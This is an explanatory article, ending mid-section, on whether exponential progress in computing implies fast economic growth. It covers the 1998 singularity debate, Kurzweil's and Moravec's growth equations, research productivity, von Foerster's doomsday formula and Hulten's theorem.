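# Does Exponential Progress in Information Technology Imply Fast Economic Change?

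## What is the objection that slow economic growth holds back fast technology?

According to *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Income per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year over the same period, as it has on average since 1870. At that rate, it doubles roughly every 35 years.

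The gap between the two rates lies behind a long dispute over the technological singularity, a hypothetical transition in which machines more intelligent than people change the world faster, or more deeply, than people can foresee. Writers who expect such a transition have often cited the pace of computing as evidence. Critics reply that growth in the richest countries has stayed about the same despite decades of exponential improvement in computers. They conclude that the economy must take up innovations more slowly than computers improve, so any great change will be gradual or late.

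### Growth, productivity and diffusion

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP excludes increases that come from higher prices. The economic growth rate is the yearly percentage rise in real GDP, or in real GDP per person when the question is how fast average income rises.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whether it is fast or slow. Its doubling time is constant: ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) for a growth rate *g*, or about 70 divided by the percentage when the rate is small. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is therefore growing exponentially, just as computing is, even though it takes about 35 years to double.

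*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) compares several doubling times. The one for computing is based on half a century of growth, and the others on the last few centuries. The two right-hand columns are calculated from these doubling times.

| Quantity | Doubling time (Hanson) | Yearly growth | Increase over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 70 years | 1.0% | 1.6 times |
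| Consumption per person | 35 years | 2.0% | 2.7 times |
| Scientific progress | 15 years | 4.7% | 10 times |
| Computing power | 2 years | 41% | 34 million times |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined. A bakery that buys a second oven and hires a second baker bakes more bread without any gain in TFP. If it finds a better way to run the shift and bakes more bread with the same oven and the same hours of work, its TFP rises. Computers can add to growth both as equipment that firms buy and as a source of better methods.

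Diffusion is the spread of an innovation from first use to general use. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, gave the mobile phone as an example in 1998. A sizeable part of the Swedish population had one by then, but Swedes still called it the "yuppie's teddy bear", a nickname from the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one. Diffusion and economic growth are different quantities, so mobile phones can spread through a whole country in a decade or two while GDP goes on rising at 2 percent a year.

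### What people mean by "singularity"

The objection applies much more to some meanings of "singularity" than to others. Two early descriptions of the idea, for example, do not concern GDP. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 another mathematician, I. J. Good, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better still.

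Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term popular. His 1993 essay predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Five years later Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists, progress will take forms that people find qualitatively harder to understand. He denied that anything need become infinite. (In mathematics a singularity can be a point where a quantity does just that, and some models of growth have one.)

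Max More, a philosopher and an early figure in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, later distinguished three uses of "singularity" in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). The first is a "prediction horizon", beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The second is a runaway of self-improving machines that leaves people behind. The third is a "surge", a historically brief but continuous transition to a posthuman condition.

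Economists use the narrower notion of an economic singularity, a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth caused by information technology or AI. Nordhaus tests this hypothesis. Others speak of explosive growth, for which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set a threshold of more than 30 percent annual growth in world output. At that rate, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years.

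A singularity in one of these senses could happen without a singularity in the others. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, jokingly imagined human beings dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Evidence about growth rates counts directly against an economic singularity, but only indirectly, if at all, against Vinge's two points.

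### The 1998 discussion

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. An open debate also ran for two weeks in September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. The economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian were invited but were not among the thirteen, so people from other fields made much of the economic case.

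The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that the world always contains such terms. In an equation of motion, a resistive term is something like friction, which keeps speed from increasing without limit.

More had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence. He doubted that superintelligence would then follow quickly and almost automatically, and that it would change everything within hours, days or at most weeks of its arrival. He argued that faster thinking helps less than people suppose, because a machine that thinks like a person, only much faster, must still run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate. A few such machines would make little visible difference. Millions of them, working together on science and organization, would bring swift improvements, but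 More expected no discontinuity in progress.

More argued against overnight change on more strictly economic grounds. He wrote that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the help of people, firms and other machines to alter the world. Unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first, physical changes would take time and be limited by "the speed and viscosity of the rest of the world". As the superintelligence became part of the economy, it would speed up the whole economy by some fraction, but it would do most of its own work at the pace of the slower organizations around it. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". As evidence, he noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had begun to appear only in the few years before he wrote, as companies rebuilt their procedures around the machines.

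The objection assumes that a superintelligence has to work through human institutions. Vinge questioned this assumption in his reply to Benford. He thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on whoever stayed behind. In reply to Sandberg, who had written about diffusion, he said that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that owners would be forced to adopt them, even after investing huge sums in older equipment. He added that anyone who argued that a change would not be profitable would have to consider who, or what, would receive the return. Vinge called these replies conjectures, and he did not estimate how long it would take to build infrastructure from nothing, which More thought would be slow. Still, More's argument is vulnerable here, because his limits apply only as long as the machines need the old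 economy. Vinge himself hoped for a slow transition, because he thought it would be much safer.

Hanson went after the reasoning behind the speed. Vinge had argued by analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world. People can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines will run the same kind of simulation faster again, and progress should speed up accordingly. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, an email to the list dated 7 September, boiled this down to the claim that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved. If growth in world output is a fair measure of progress, he saw two immediate problems:

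1. Growth rates rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster.
2. Computer processors became enormously faster over the last century, and growth rates rose little.

If Hanson's facts are right, faster processors are not necessary for faster growth and have not, so far, been sufficient for it. This is strong evidence against a theory based on processor speed, but weaker evidence against one based on the total amount of thinking, because human brains became far more numerous over the same hundred thousand years without becoming faster. Davidson also finds that growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, although growth per person at the economic frontier has been constant for 150 years. He explains the acceleration partly by feedback, in which rising output enlarged the stocks of labour,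 capital and technology, which raised output further. So the history that Hanson cited against Vinge is also a reason to doubt that 2 percent is a natural ceiling on growth.

Hanson also argued, in his comment on Vinge's essay, that a one-time cut in the time calculations take is a one-time cut in certain production costs, so it raises the level of world output once but doesn't raise the growth rate afterwards. Suppose faster machines made every firm 10 percent more productive this year. Output would stay 10 percent higher, but next year's growth would return to its old rate unless the machines improved again. Computers did improve every year for decades, so output should have kept jumping. These jumps had little visible effect on the growth rate, which suggests either that each one was small or that something else was slowing down at the same time.

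Vinge's replies contain one possible reason why the jumps might be small that does not involve institutions. If the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, exponential progress in hardware would yield only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge offered this as the explanation that analysts in 2050 might give if no singularity had happened, without claiming that it was true.

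The programmer Hal Finney answered Hanson on the same day. He suggested that simulation tools might contribute almost nothing until computing power passes a threshold, and that the world's computers in 1998 might still be below it. He proposed comparing total human brainpower with total computer power. If computing kept growing as it had, machines would make up most of the sum within a few decades. If they could also use problem-solving methods as good as people's, the capacity to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. On this view, the flat growth rate of the twentieth century is what we should expect before the threshold, and is weak evidence about growth after it.

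Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. He thought laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead, others would hang back, and others would try to hold things together. He called the result "social shear" and noted that shear strain in materials often ends in a sudden break.

Hanson's reply to this became the core of the objection. He wrote that growth had been like that for a long time. People have always had many more ideas than they could carry out, and the rate at which they can absorb changes has long helped limit growth. Many more new ideas would therefore add to the backlog and leave the pace of change about the same.

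In replying to Finney's sum of brains and computers, he conceded more than he seems to have noticed. He wrote that even if total computer power were what mattered, and even if it kept growing at its present rate once it dominated the economy, the doubling time would be "maybe" two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year, which is explosive growth by Davidson's threshold. Part of the dispute in 1998 was over whether change would take weeks or years, so someone who doubted it would take weeks could still hold a view that is quite radical by present standards.

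The debate ended without a real dispute over speed. By 17 September, only Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, seemed willing to defend sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy, as Hanson (1998) observed in *Singularity*, another email to the list. Vinge had retreated to his two points, and Hanson concluded that Vinge's opinions about timing and speed, though dramatic, were not part of what Vinge meant by "singularity". This makes the later literature odd, because the objection from slow growth began as a criticism of Vinge but applies to a part of his view that he declined to treat as essential.

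### More and Kurzweil in 2002

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did treat speed as essential, and he based his forecasts on measured trends in computing. In a written debate with him in 2002, More found these trends compelling for the invention of new technologies, at least those that computation drives, but not necessarily for "their full implementation and effects". He pointed out that steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the Internet had each taken decades to go from introduction to widespread effects. Inventors had made fuel cells decades earlier, but these only then seemed ready to contribute much to the energy supply.

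More's best evidence came from his own work with businesses. Companies were buying powerful software to manage their supply chains and customer relations, and the customer relations projects had a notoriously high failure rate. They failed because firms planned badly and did not change their procedures or their employees' incentives to fit the software, not because the software was bad. He called such psychological and cultural factors "future shock absorbers". He also thought programming languages and tools were improving slowly. He concluded that different parts of technology and of human life would advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster".

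Kurzweil replied that adoption itself was speeding up, and he charted how long various technologies took to get from invention to use by a quarter of the US population. He also reversed the causation, arguing that the exponentially growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially. He described recessions, even the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of that trend, after which output "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. He granted that technologies that do not consist of information improve more slowly, but said that they too improve exponentially. He estimated that productivity in writing software doubles about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors.

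Neither reply fully answers More's objection. Adoption times measure how long a technology takes to reach a quarter of the population, but More's customer-management projects failed in firms that already had the software, so the lag he describes could remain even if adoption were instant. Steady economic growth of 2 percent a year is exponential, but the critics' complaint is that the exponent is so small. If anything, Kurzweil's figures for software strengthen that complaint. A six-year doubling time means growth of about 12 percent a year, while hardware, a closely related field, doubles annually. To answer More, Kurzweil would have to show that fast growth in hardware speeds up the slower growth in software and the economy.

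More said he could not estimate how much these factors would delay the transition. It might be a couple of years or twenty. He also expected them to stop holding technology back eventually. Once people understood minds and societies well enough to modify them, practice would quickly catch up with technology, so Kurzweil's curves might overstate early progress and understate later progress. More expected a posthuman singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil expected that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that judges take it for a person, and that the singularity would come around 2045. He thought his and More's predictions might be only five years apart.

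### Three claims in one objection

People who raise the objection tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Fast progress in computing has not brought fast economic growth.
2. The rest of the economy sets how fast innovations take effect.
3. Therefore a singularity will be slow, or distant.

The historical record supports the claim about past growth well. Jones (2026) restates it for the present in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years and that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by 2.7 over fifty years.

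It is less clear how much this proves about computers, because nobody can observe what growth would have been without them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the economist Timothy Taylor, raises the possibility that the country needed the whole extraordinary run of inventions since 1870 just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, computers contributed a great deal, and growth would have slowed without them. Finney's threshold complicates the matter further, because a flat growth line is evidence only about the computers that existed during the period it covers.

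A shortage of something an innovation has to work with can hold it back. The usual wording of the objection obscures this by blaming slow growth, which is a result, measured by comparing an economy's total output with last year's. Hanson's list of necessary inputs includes land, energy, specialized labour, places to dispose of waste, channels of distribution and regulatory approval, among other things. When one input improves rapidly and another lags, the slower one comes to limit the whole process. Computer hardware was getting cheaper very fast in 1998, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the business that was to use them could not be cut as quickly. Similarly, if the cost of generating electricity fell to almost nothing, the short-run effect on the economy would be minor, in Hanson's account, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it.

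Hanson also makes a less familiar argument about investment. In his model, overall growth speeds up only if a technology greatly raises the return on the worst project still worth funding. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more profitable may not do this, because investors compete to start those projects first. They start them so early that the projects barely pay, which eliminates the extra return. To change the growth rate, a technology must improve almost every kind of capital. Computers had not done so, and Hanson found it hard to avoid concluding that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very broadly useful technology.

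It does not follow that a singularity must be slow or distant, partly because these are separate predictions. A transition could begin next year and take half a century, or begin in 2100 and take five years. Hanson's paper suggests a distant but fast transition, since it extrapolates past trends to a fast-growth economy in roughly 150 years, brought on by the accumulation of all new technologies. The change More predicted was drawn out but fairly near, and he attributed at most twenty years of delay to lagging institutions.

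The inference also assumes that whatever limits the effect of computers today will still limit machines that can do much more. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, accepted something like this in 1965. He believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet foresaw a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus, who finds no sign that a singularity is near, thinks Simon was probably wrong to combine the two, because productivity would greatly accelerate if computers could do everything that people do. Hanson's list is partly physical, and machines of any ability will need land, raw materials and energy. But specialized labour and regulatory approval, also on the list, depend on people, as do many of the brakes that More described. A machine that only calculates has to wait for those people, but the growth figures of the last 150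 years cannot show whether a machine that could replace them would also have to wait. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that still limit output.

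## When does steady exponential growth turn into an explosion?

Both sides of the early debates described progress in computing as exponential, but exponential growth alone never becomes an explosion. Its doubling time stays constant, so there is no date at which the quantity becomes infinite. In More and Kurzweil, Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts slowly and becomes explosive past the "knee of the curve". The knee is an effect of how the graph is drawn, because changing the scale of the vertical axis moves it to a different year.

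A true explosion requires doubling times that shrink. *1960* (2019), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in Slate Star Codex Abridged, imagines a population of 100 million in the year 1 that takes 1,000 years to double, with every later doubling taking half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. The intervals of 1,000, 500, 250 and so on never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before about the year 2000. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

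Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic depends on feedback, that is, on how strongly the growth so far speeds up the growth to come.

### Kurzweil's and Moravec's equations

Kurzweil wrote this feedback down. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

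V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge then grows at the constant rate c₁c₂, and computing power grows with it. Better computers produce knowledge that produces better computers, but this loop is only strong enough to sustain that growth rate.

Kurzweil's data showed faster-than-exponential growth. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. To account for this, he added *N*, the world's spending on computation, which he assumed to grow exponentially at its own rate. Knowledge now grows according to dW/dt = c₂NV, so its growth rate rises in proportion to *N*. The solution is a double exponential, which has an exponentially growing growth rate but is still finite at every date. (The solution Kurzweil printed, an exponential of *t*², grows more slowly than the one his equation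 yields.)

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asks why *N*, spending on computers, should grow independently of *W*, knowledge. If knowledge makes the economy richer, *N* should rise with *W*, and any positive feedback of this kind gives the equations a singularity at a finite date. Kurzweil's equations leave out the effect of technology on the economy, although he told More that the power of technology drives economic growth.

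The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that Kurzweil's first assumption was too pessimistic anyway, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. One invention might be an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation. Another might be a chip design that gets twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a third a type of circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make a computer eight times as powerful. If each invention adds one unit to knowledge, computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, so *V* = exp(*W*). Substituting this into dW/dt = *V* gives

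V = 1/(T − t)

where *T* depends on the starting level. Computing power becomes infinite at time *T*. Moravec remarked that for part of its course one might mistake this curve for an exponential.

He conceded that *V* = exp(*W*) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of it may take more computation. But he still got a singularity when he weakened the assumption to *V* = exp(√*W*), and even when he replaced the square root with a fourth root. Kurzweil derived a singularity from his own premises. If both the power of each computer and the spending on computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises as *W*². Adding a constant for what people contribute unaided gives d*W*/d*t* = *W*² + 1, whose solution, *W* = tan(*t*), reaches infinity at *t* = π/2.

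Growth can become explosive if its rate rises only slightly faster than in proportion to the level of knowledge. In one of the variants that Sandberg reviews, d*W*/dt = *W*(1 + log *W*), knowledge grows as a double exponential and stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil, in a later exchange that Sandberg quotes, defended a formula of the finite kind. He argued that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it serves, but that the value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. He thought the data might justify a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. A few decades of computer prices could hardly distinguish the logarithm from its square, so the choice between a very fast "surge" and a "wall" rests mostly on assumptions.

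### How far away the infinity is

All the cases in which growth depends on a power of what already exists fit one equation:

dW/dt = kW^p

Dividing both sides by *W* shows that the growth rate is *kW*^(p−1). If *p* is below one, the growth rate falls as *W* gets larger. If *p* equals one, it stays constant and growth is exponential. If *p* is above one, it rises, and integrating the equation from an initial growth rate *g* gives the time to infinity:

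T = 1/(g(p − 1))

After *t* years the growth rate is *g*/(1 − *t*/*T*), so it doubles halfway to the singularity.

| Initial growth rate | Exponent *p* | Growth rate doubles after | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 2% | 1.1 | 250 years | 500 years |
| 40% | 1.1 | 12.5 years | 25 years |

A singularity in the formula may therefore be far in the future. When *p* is 1.1, the growth rate rises only with the tenth root of *W*, so *W* has to grow about a thousandfold before the rate doubles. An economy on this path that grew by 2 percent a year today would be growing by 2.5 percent a century from now, and economists might still disagree about whether growth had sped up. With *p* = 2, an economy that grew by 2 percent in 1870 would have become infinite in 1920, so the historical record counts against strong feedback.

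The bottom row uses roughly the growth rate of computing power. With the same exponent, the model reaches infinity in one-twentieth of the time it takes for an economy growing by 2 percent. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether the feedback loop can run within the computer industry alone or has to include the whole economy.

Some growth theorists reject any equation with *p* above one because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this argument would rule out too much. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take to mark where the theory stops applying. A growth formula can likewise fit well for a long time and fail only near the end, when factors it leaves out begin to matter. Exponential growth in physical resources is also impossible in the long run, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume of space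 within reach grows at most with the cube of time. The impossibility of infinity is a good reason not to take the formula's final date literally, but it doesn't rule out a long period of accelerating growth before then.

### Why more and more research yields only steady growth

In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge produces knowledge with the help of computers, and researchers hardly appear. Economists usually put them in with an idea production function, an equation for how research effort and existing knowledge produce new knowledge:

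dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity they make possible, *L* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually between zero and one, because some researchers may duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the number of new ideas. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas mainly help researchers find new ones, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones.

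Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, *c L*^λ *A*^(φ−1). If φ is below one, the growing stock of ideas pulls this rate down while growing research effort pushes it up. The rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel. Let *n* be the growth rate of research effort. Then *L*^λ grows at the rate λ*n*, and *A*^(1−φ) grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting these equal gives

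growth rate of ideas = λn/(1 − φ)

If λ = 1, φ = −1 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent a year. The research sector doubles about every eighteen years, but the growth rate of ideas stays constant. That rate doesn't depend on the constant *c*, so a tool that makes every researcher permanently twice as productive speeds up growth for a while but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. If research effort stops growing, people still have new ideas, but the growth rate drifts towards zero.

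In the idea production function, exponentially growing research effort yields only constant growth because each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, not because the economy is slow to absorb innovations. The critics, by contrast, take 2 percent a year as the speed at which the economy can absorb them. Davidson describes the richest economies as settled into a balance between rising numbers of researchers and diminishing returns to research. He notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while growth in income per person has stayed constant. That would be hard to explain if φ were equal to one, because a growing research sector would then have produced accelerating growth.

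The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If the number of researchers rises while growth stays constant, their productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The paper's leading example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. At today's research productivity, a workforce as large as that of the early 1970s would raise chip density by about 2 percent a year instead of about 40 percent.

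Research productivity has also fallen outside electronics. According to a summary of the research from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the number of researchers has had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, to offset the decline. Life expectancy has risen by about two years per decade since 1950, but this took an almost 16-fold increase in effective research. Across 15,000 American companies, research productivity fell by 9 percent a year, so the same growth would take 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years earlier. Research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the paper. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extends the finding beyond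 the United States.

These figures also show how unusual computing is. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by a little over 5 percent a year, while income per person grows by 2 percent, so each 1 percent increase in effort has come with slightly less than 0.4 percent more income. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about 45 years, or between 6 and 7 percent a year, and each 1 percent increase has come with about 5 percent more transistors. The comparison is rough, and transistors aren't income, but it suggests that ideas have become harder to find in both chipmaking and the wider economy, and that returns to research diminish far more steeply in the wider economy.

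Research productivity may have fallen because researchers heavily duplicate each other's work (a low λ) or because the easy ideas have been used up (a low φ). Both lead to the same steady growth rate, and Bloom and his co-authors' aggregate figures determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), so they cannot distinguish between the two causes. Their results also do not guarantee that growth will stay at 2 percent. Davidson expects the number of researchers to rise more slowly as population growth slows this century, and considers stagnation highly plausible. Sandberg cites a more pessimistic rule than the idea production function, Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of the money spent, so exponentially growing budgets produce only a steady flow of important results.

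### Why growth accelerated for thousands of years

So far *L* has grown for reasons outside the equation. For most of history it probably did not. In the poor societies that Thomas Malthus described, better methods of farming fed more people, the population grew until everyone was back near subsistence, and the larger population then had more ideas. If the number of people having ideas rises as *A*^b, the idea production function becomes

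dA/dt = cA^(φ + λb)

and the exponent *p* is now φ + λ*b*. It can exceed one even if φ is well below one. Diminishing returns to research do not prevent an explosion as long as ideas produce enough new researchers.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a much-cited model of this loop, which Sandberg describes. Kremer assumed that income per person stays at subsistence and that technology grows in proportion to both population and existing technology. As technology improves, the land can support more people, and the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the case *p* = 2. Kremer tested this prediction and found that it held over most of history.

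Three engineers at the University of Illinois had fitted almost the same curve long before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. They suspected that the opposite might hold for creatures that can communicate, since larger numbers can form better coalitions against nature. So they let net growth per person rise with population and fitted the resulting formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

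N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 percent. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to *p* of almost exactly 2, and in the fitted equation the population becomes infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper calculates that, using the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

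Von Foerster's paper predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* and takes the paper's larger point to be that societies regulate themselves, so extrapolating from their past will fail. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to just over two children, and warned that it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

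The day has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Alexander dates the formula's failure to 1961, Sandberg to around 1970, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, to around 1993. The 1993 date is consistent with an earlier break, because a fall in the growth rate takes time to show in the total. The formula gives about 5.5 billion people for 1993, which is close to the actual figure, but 17 billion for 2016.

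In the demographic transition, families that grew richer began to have fewer children, so more output led to higher incomes instead of more people. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in the leading economies, and it reached much of the rest of the world later. Machines made up for some of the missing labour, but, as Slate Star Codex Abridged puts it, "tractors can't invent things". Without the feedback loop between output and population, capital and technology did not have the increasing returns that acceleration requires, so growth at the frontier settled at a constant rate. Davidson and Alexander both expect the loop to close again if AI systems can replace researchers, because money could then buy research directly.

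World output shows the same long acceleration. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a power law to estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047. In his data, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. But the curve continues through the demographic transition, after which the main cause of the acceleration no longer operated. A good fit to earlier data is weak evidence that the curve will continue once that cause has stopped. Von Foerster's formula had fitted two thousand years of data when it met the same problem.

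### Hanson's separate modes

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides the same history into eras of steady exponential growth with abrupt transitions between them, rather than a single accelerating curve. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut it to about 15. Each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before, and each transition took much less time than one doubling in the old era.

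Hanson argues that most inventions, even great ones such as fire, writing and computers, did not change the basic growth rate of their era. A very few raise it sharply, and he thinks machines able to do most human mental work could be the next to do so. If the new era followed the pattern of the last two, he projects, the world economy would double every week to every month. That projection does not quite follow from his own numbers, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. In an earlier paper, which Sandberg describes, Hanson estimated doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years for successive eras. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives nine days to five and a half weeks, which is close to his projection. But a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, around four times as fast as world output grows now.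 The projected speed of the next era therefore depends on how one measures growth in the present one.

The two readings disagree most sharply about the Industrial Revolution. Hanson treats it as one of the great breaks in history. Alexander, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that it may not have been a break in the growth of total output. If output was following a hyperbola, growth would have become very fast around then anyway. On this view, incomes rose because output began to grow faster than the population could. Hanson found in his earlier paper that a hyperbola fitted the record worse than a set of exponentials did. This is weaker support for his reading than it seems, because several exponentials, each with its own growth rate and starting point, can be adjusted to fit the data more flexibly than a single hyperbola can.

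The data may not be good enough to decide. Hanson's growth rate for hunter-gatherers rests on a rise from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over roughly two million years, and assumes fairly steady growth in between. Almost any curve could fit those two points. He says the eras become more speculative the further back one looks, and his pattern of jumps is based on only two transitions. Alexander admits that his reading depends on eyeballing heavily transformed graphs and dismissing many outliers. British output looks hyperbolic only between about 1650 and 1850, because plagues disrupt the fit before that period and falling birth rates disrupt it afterward.

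Some of the graphs also make the hyperbolic fit look better than it is. A hyperbola appears as a straight line if the years are spaced by the logarithm of the time left until an end date, which whoever draws the graph has to choose first. On the axis that Davidson reproduces, which counts down to 2050, the four centuries from 1250 to 1650 take up as much room as the fifty years from 1950 to 2000. Curves based on lists of historic turning points are worse, as Sandberg warns, because recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic than remote ones. One such formula, based on five data points, has humanity's great "mindsteps" coming at ever shorter intervals that shrink towards zero as 2053 approaches. A formula that fits two millennia can also give absurd results outside them. Von Foerster and his colleagues traced theirs back to a population of one and got a date 200 billion years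 ago, long before the universe existed.

Because the ancient data are poor, Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth since about 1900, where the figures are better, when forecasting the near future. The further ahead he forecasts, the more weight he gives to the long acceleration. He argues that even someone who distrusts all of these curves should not take 120 years of steady growth as proof that growth cannot speed up again.

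## Why has cheap computing not made the whole economy grow fast?

Curves like Roodman's and Hanson's treat world output as a single quantity, but some sectors improve very fast and others hardly at all. Hanson argues that each improvement in computers should bring a one-time jump in output. The size of that jump can be calculated from a theorem about how sectors add up.

### How much a fast sector adds

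The economist Charles Hulten published the theorem in 1978. Hulten's theorem applies to competitive economies with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output. In such an economy, a small improvement in one sector raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the improvement multiplied by the sector's share of GDP. Suppose a sector with 4 percent of GDP improves by 20 percent a year, and the rest of the economy by 1 percent:

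0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 1% = 0.80% + 0.96% = 1.76%

The fast sector improves twenty times as fast as everything else, but total growth is only about three-quarters of a percentage point higher than it would be if every sector improved by 1 percent. To raise total growth to 10 percent, such a small sector would have to more than triple its productivity every year.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) derives the theorem by adding up the output of every task in the economy at market prices. When one task becomes easier, people and machines move between tasks, and prices change. These adjustments barely affect the total, because in a competitive economy the last hour of work was already worth about as much in one task as in another. The total therefore grows by roughly the direct improvement in each task, weighted by how much people spend on that task. So a billion extra calculations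 add to GDP only what people are willing to pay for them.

The theorem is exact only for very small changes. Over decades, a sector's share of spending also changes, and growth can speed up if that share rises or slow down if it falls.

### Why the share can shrink

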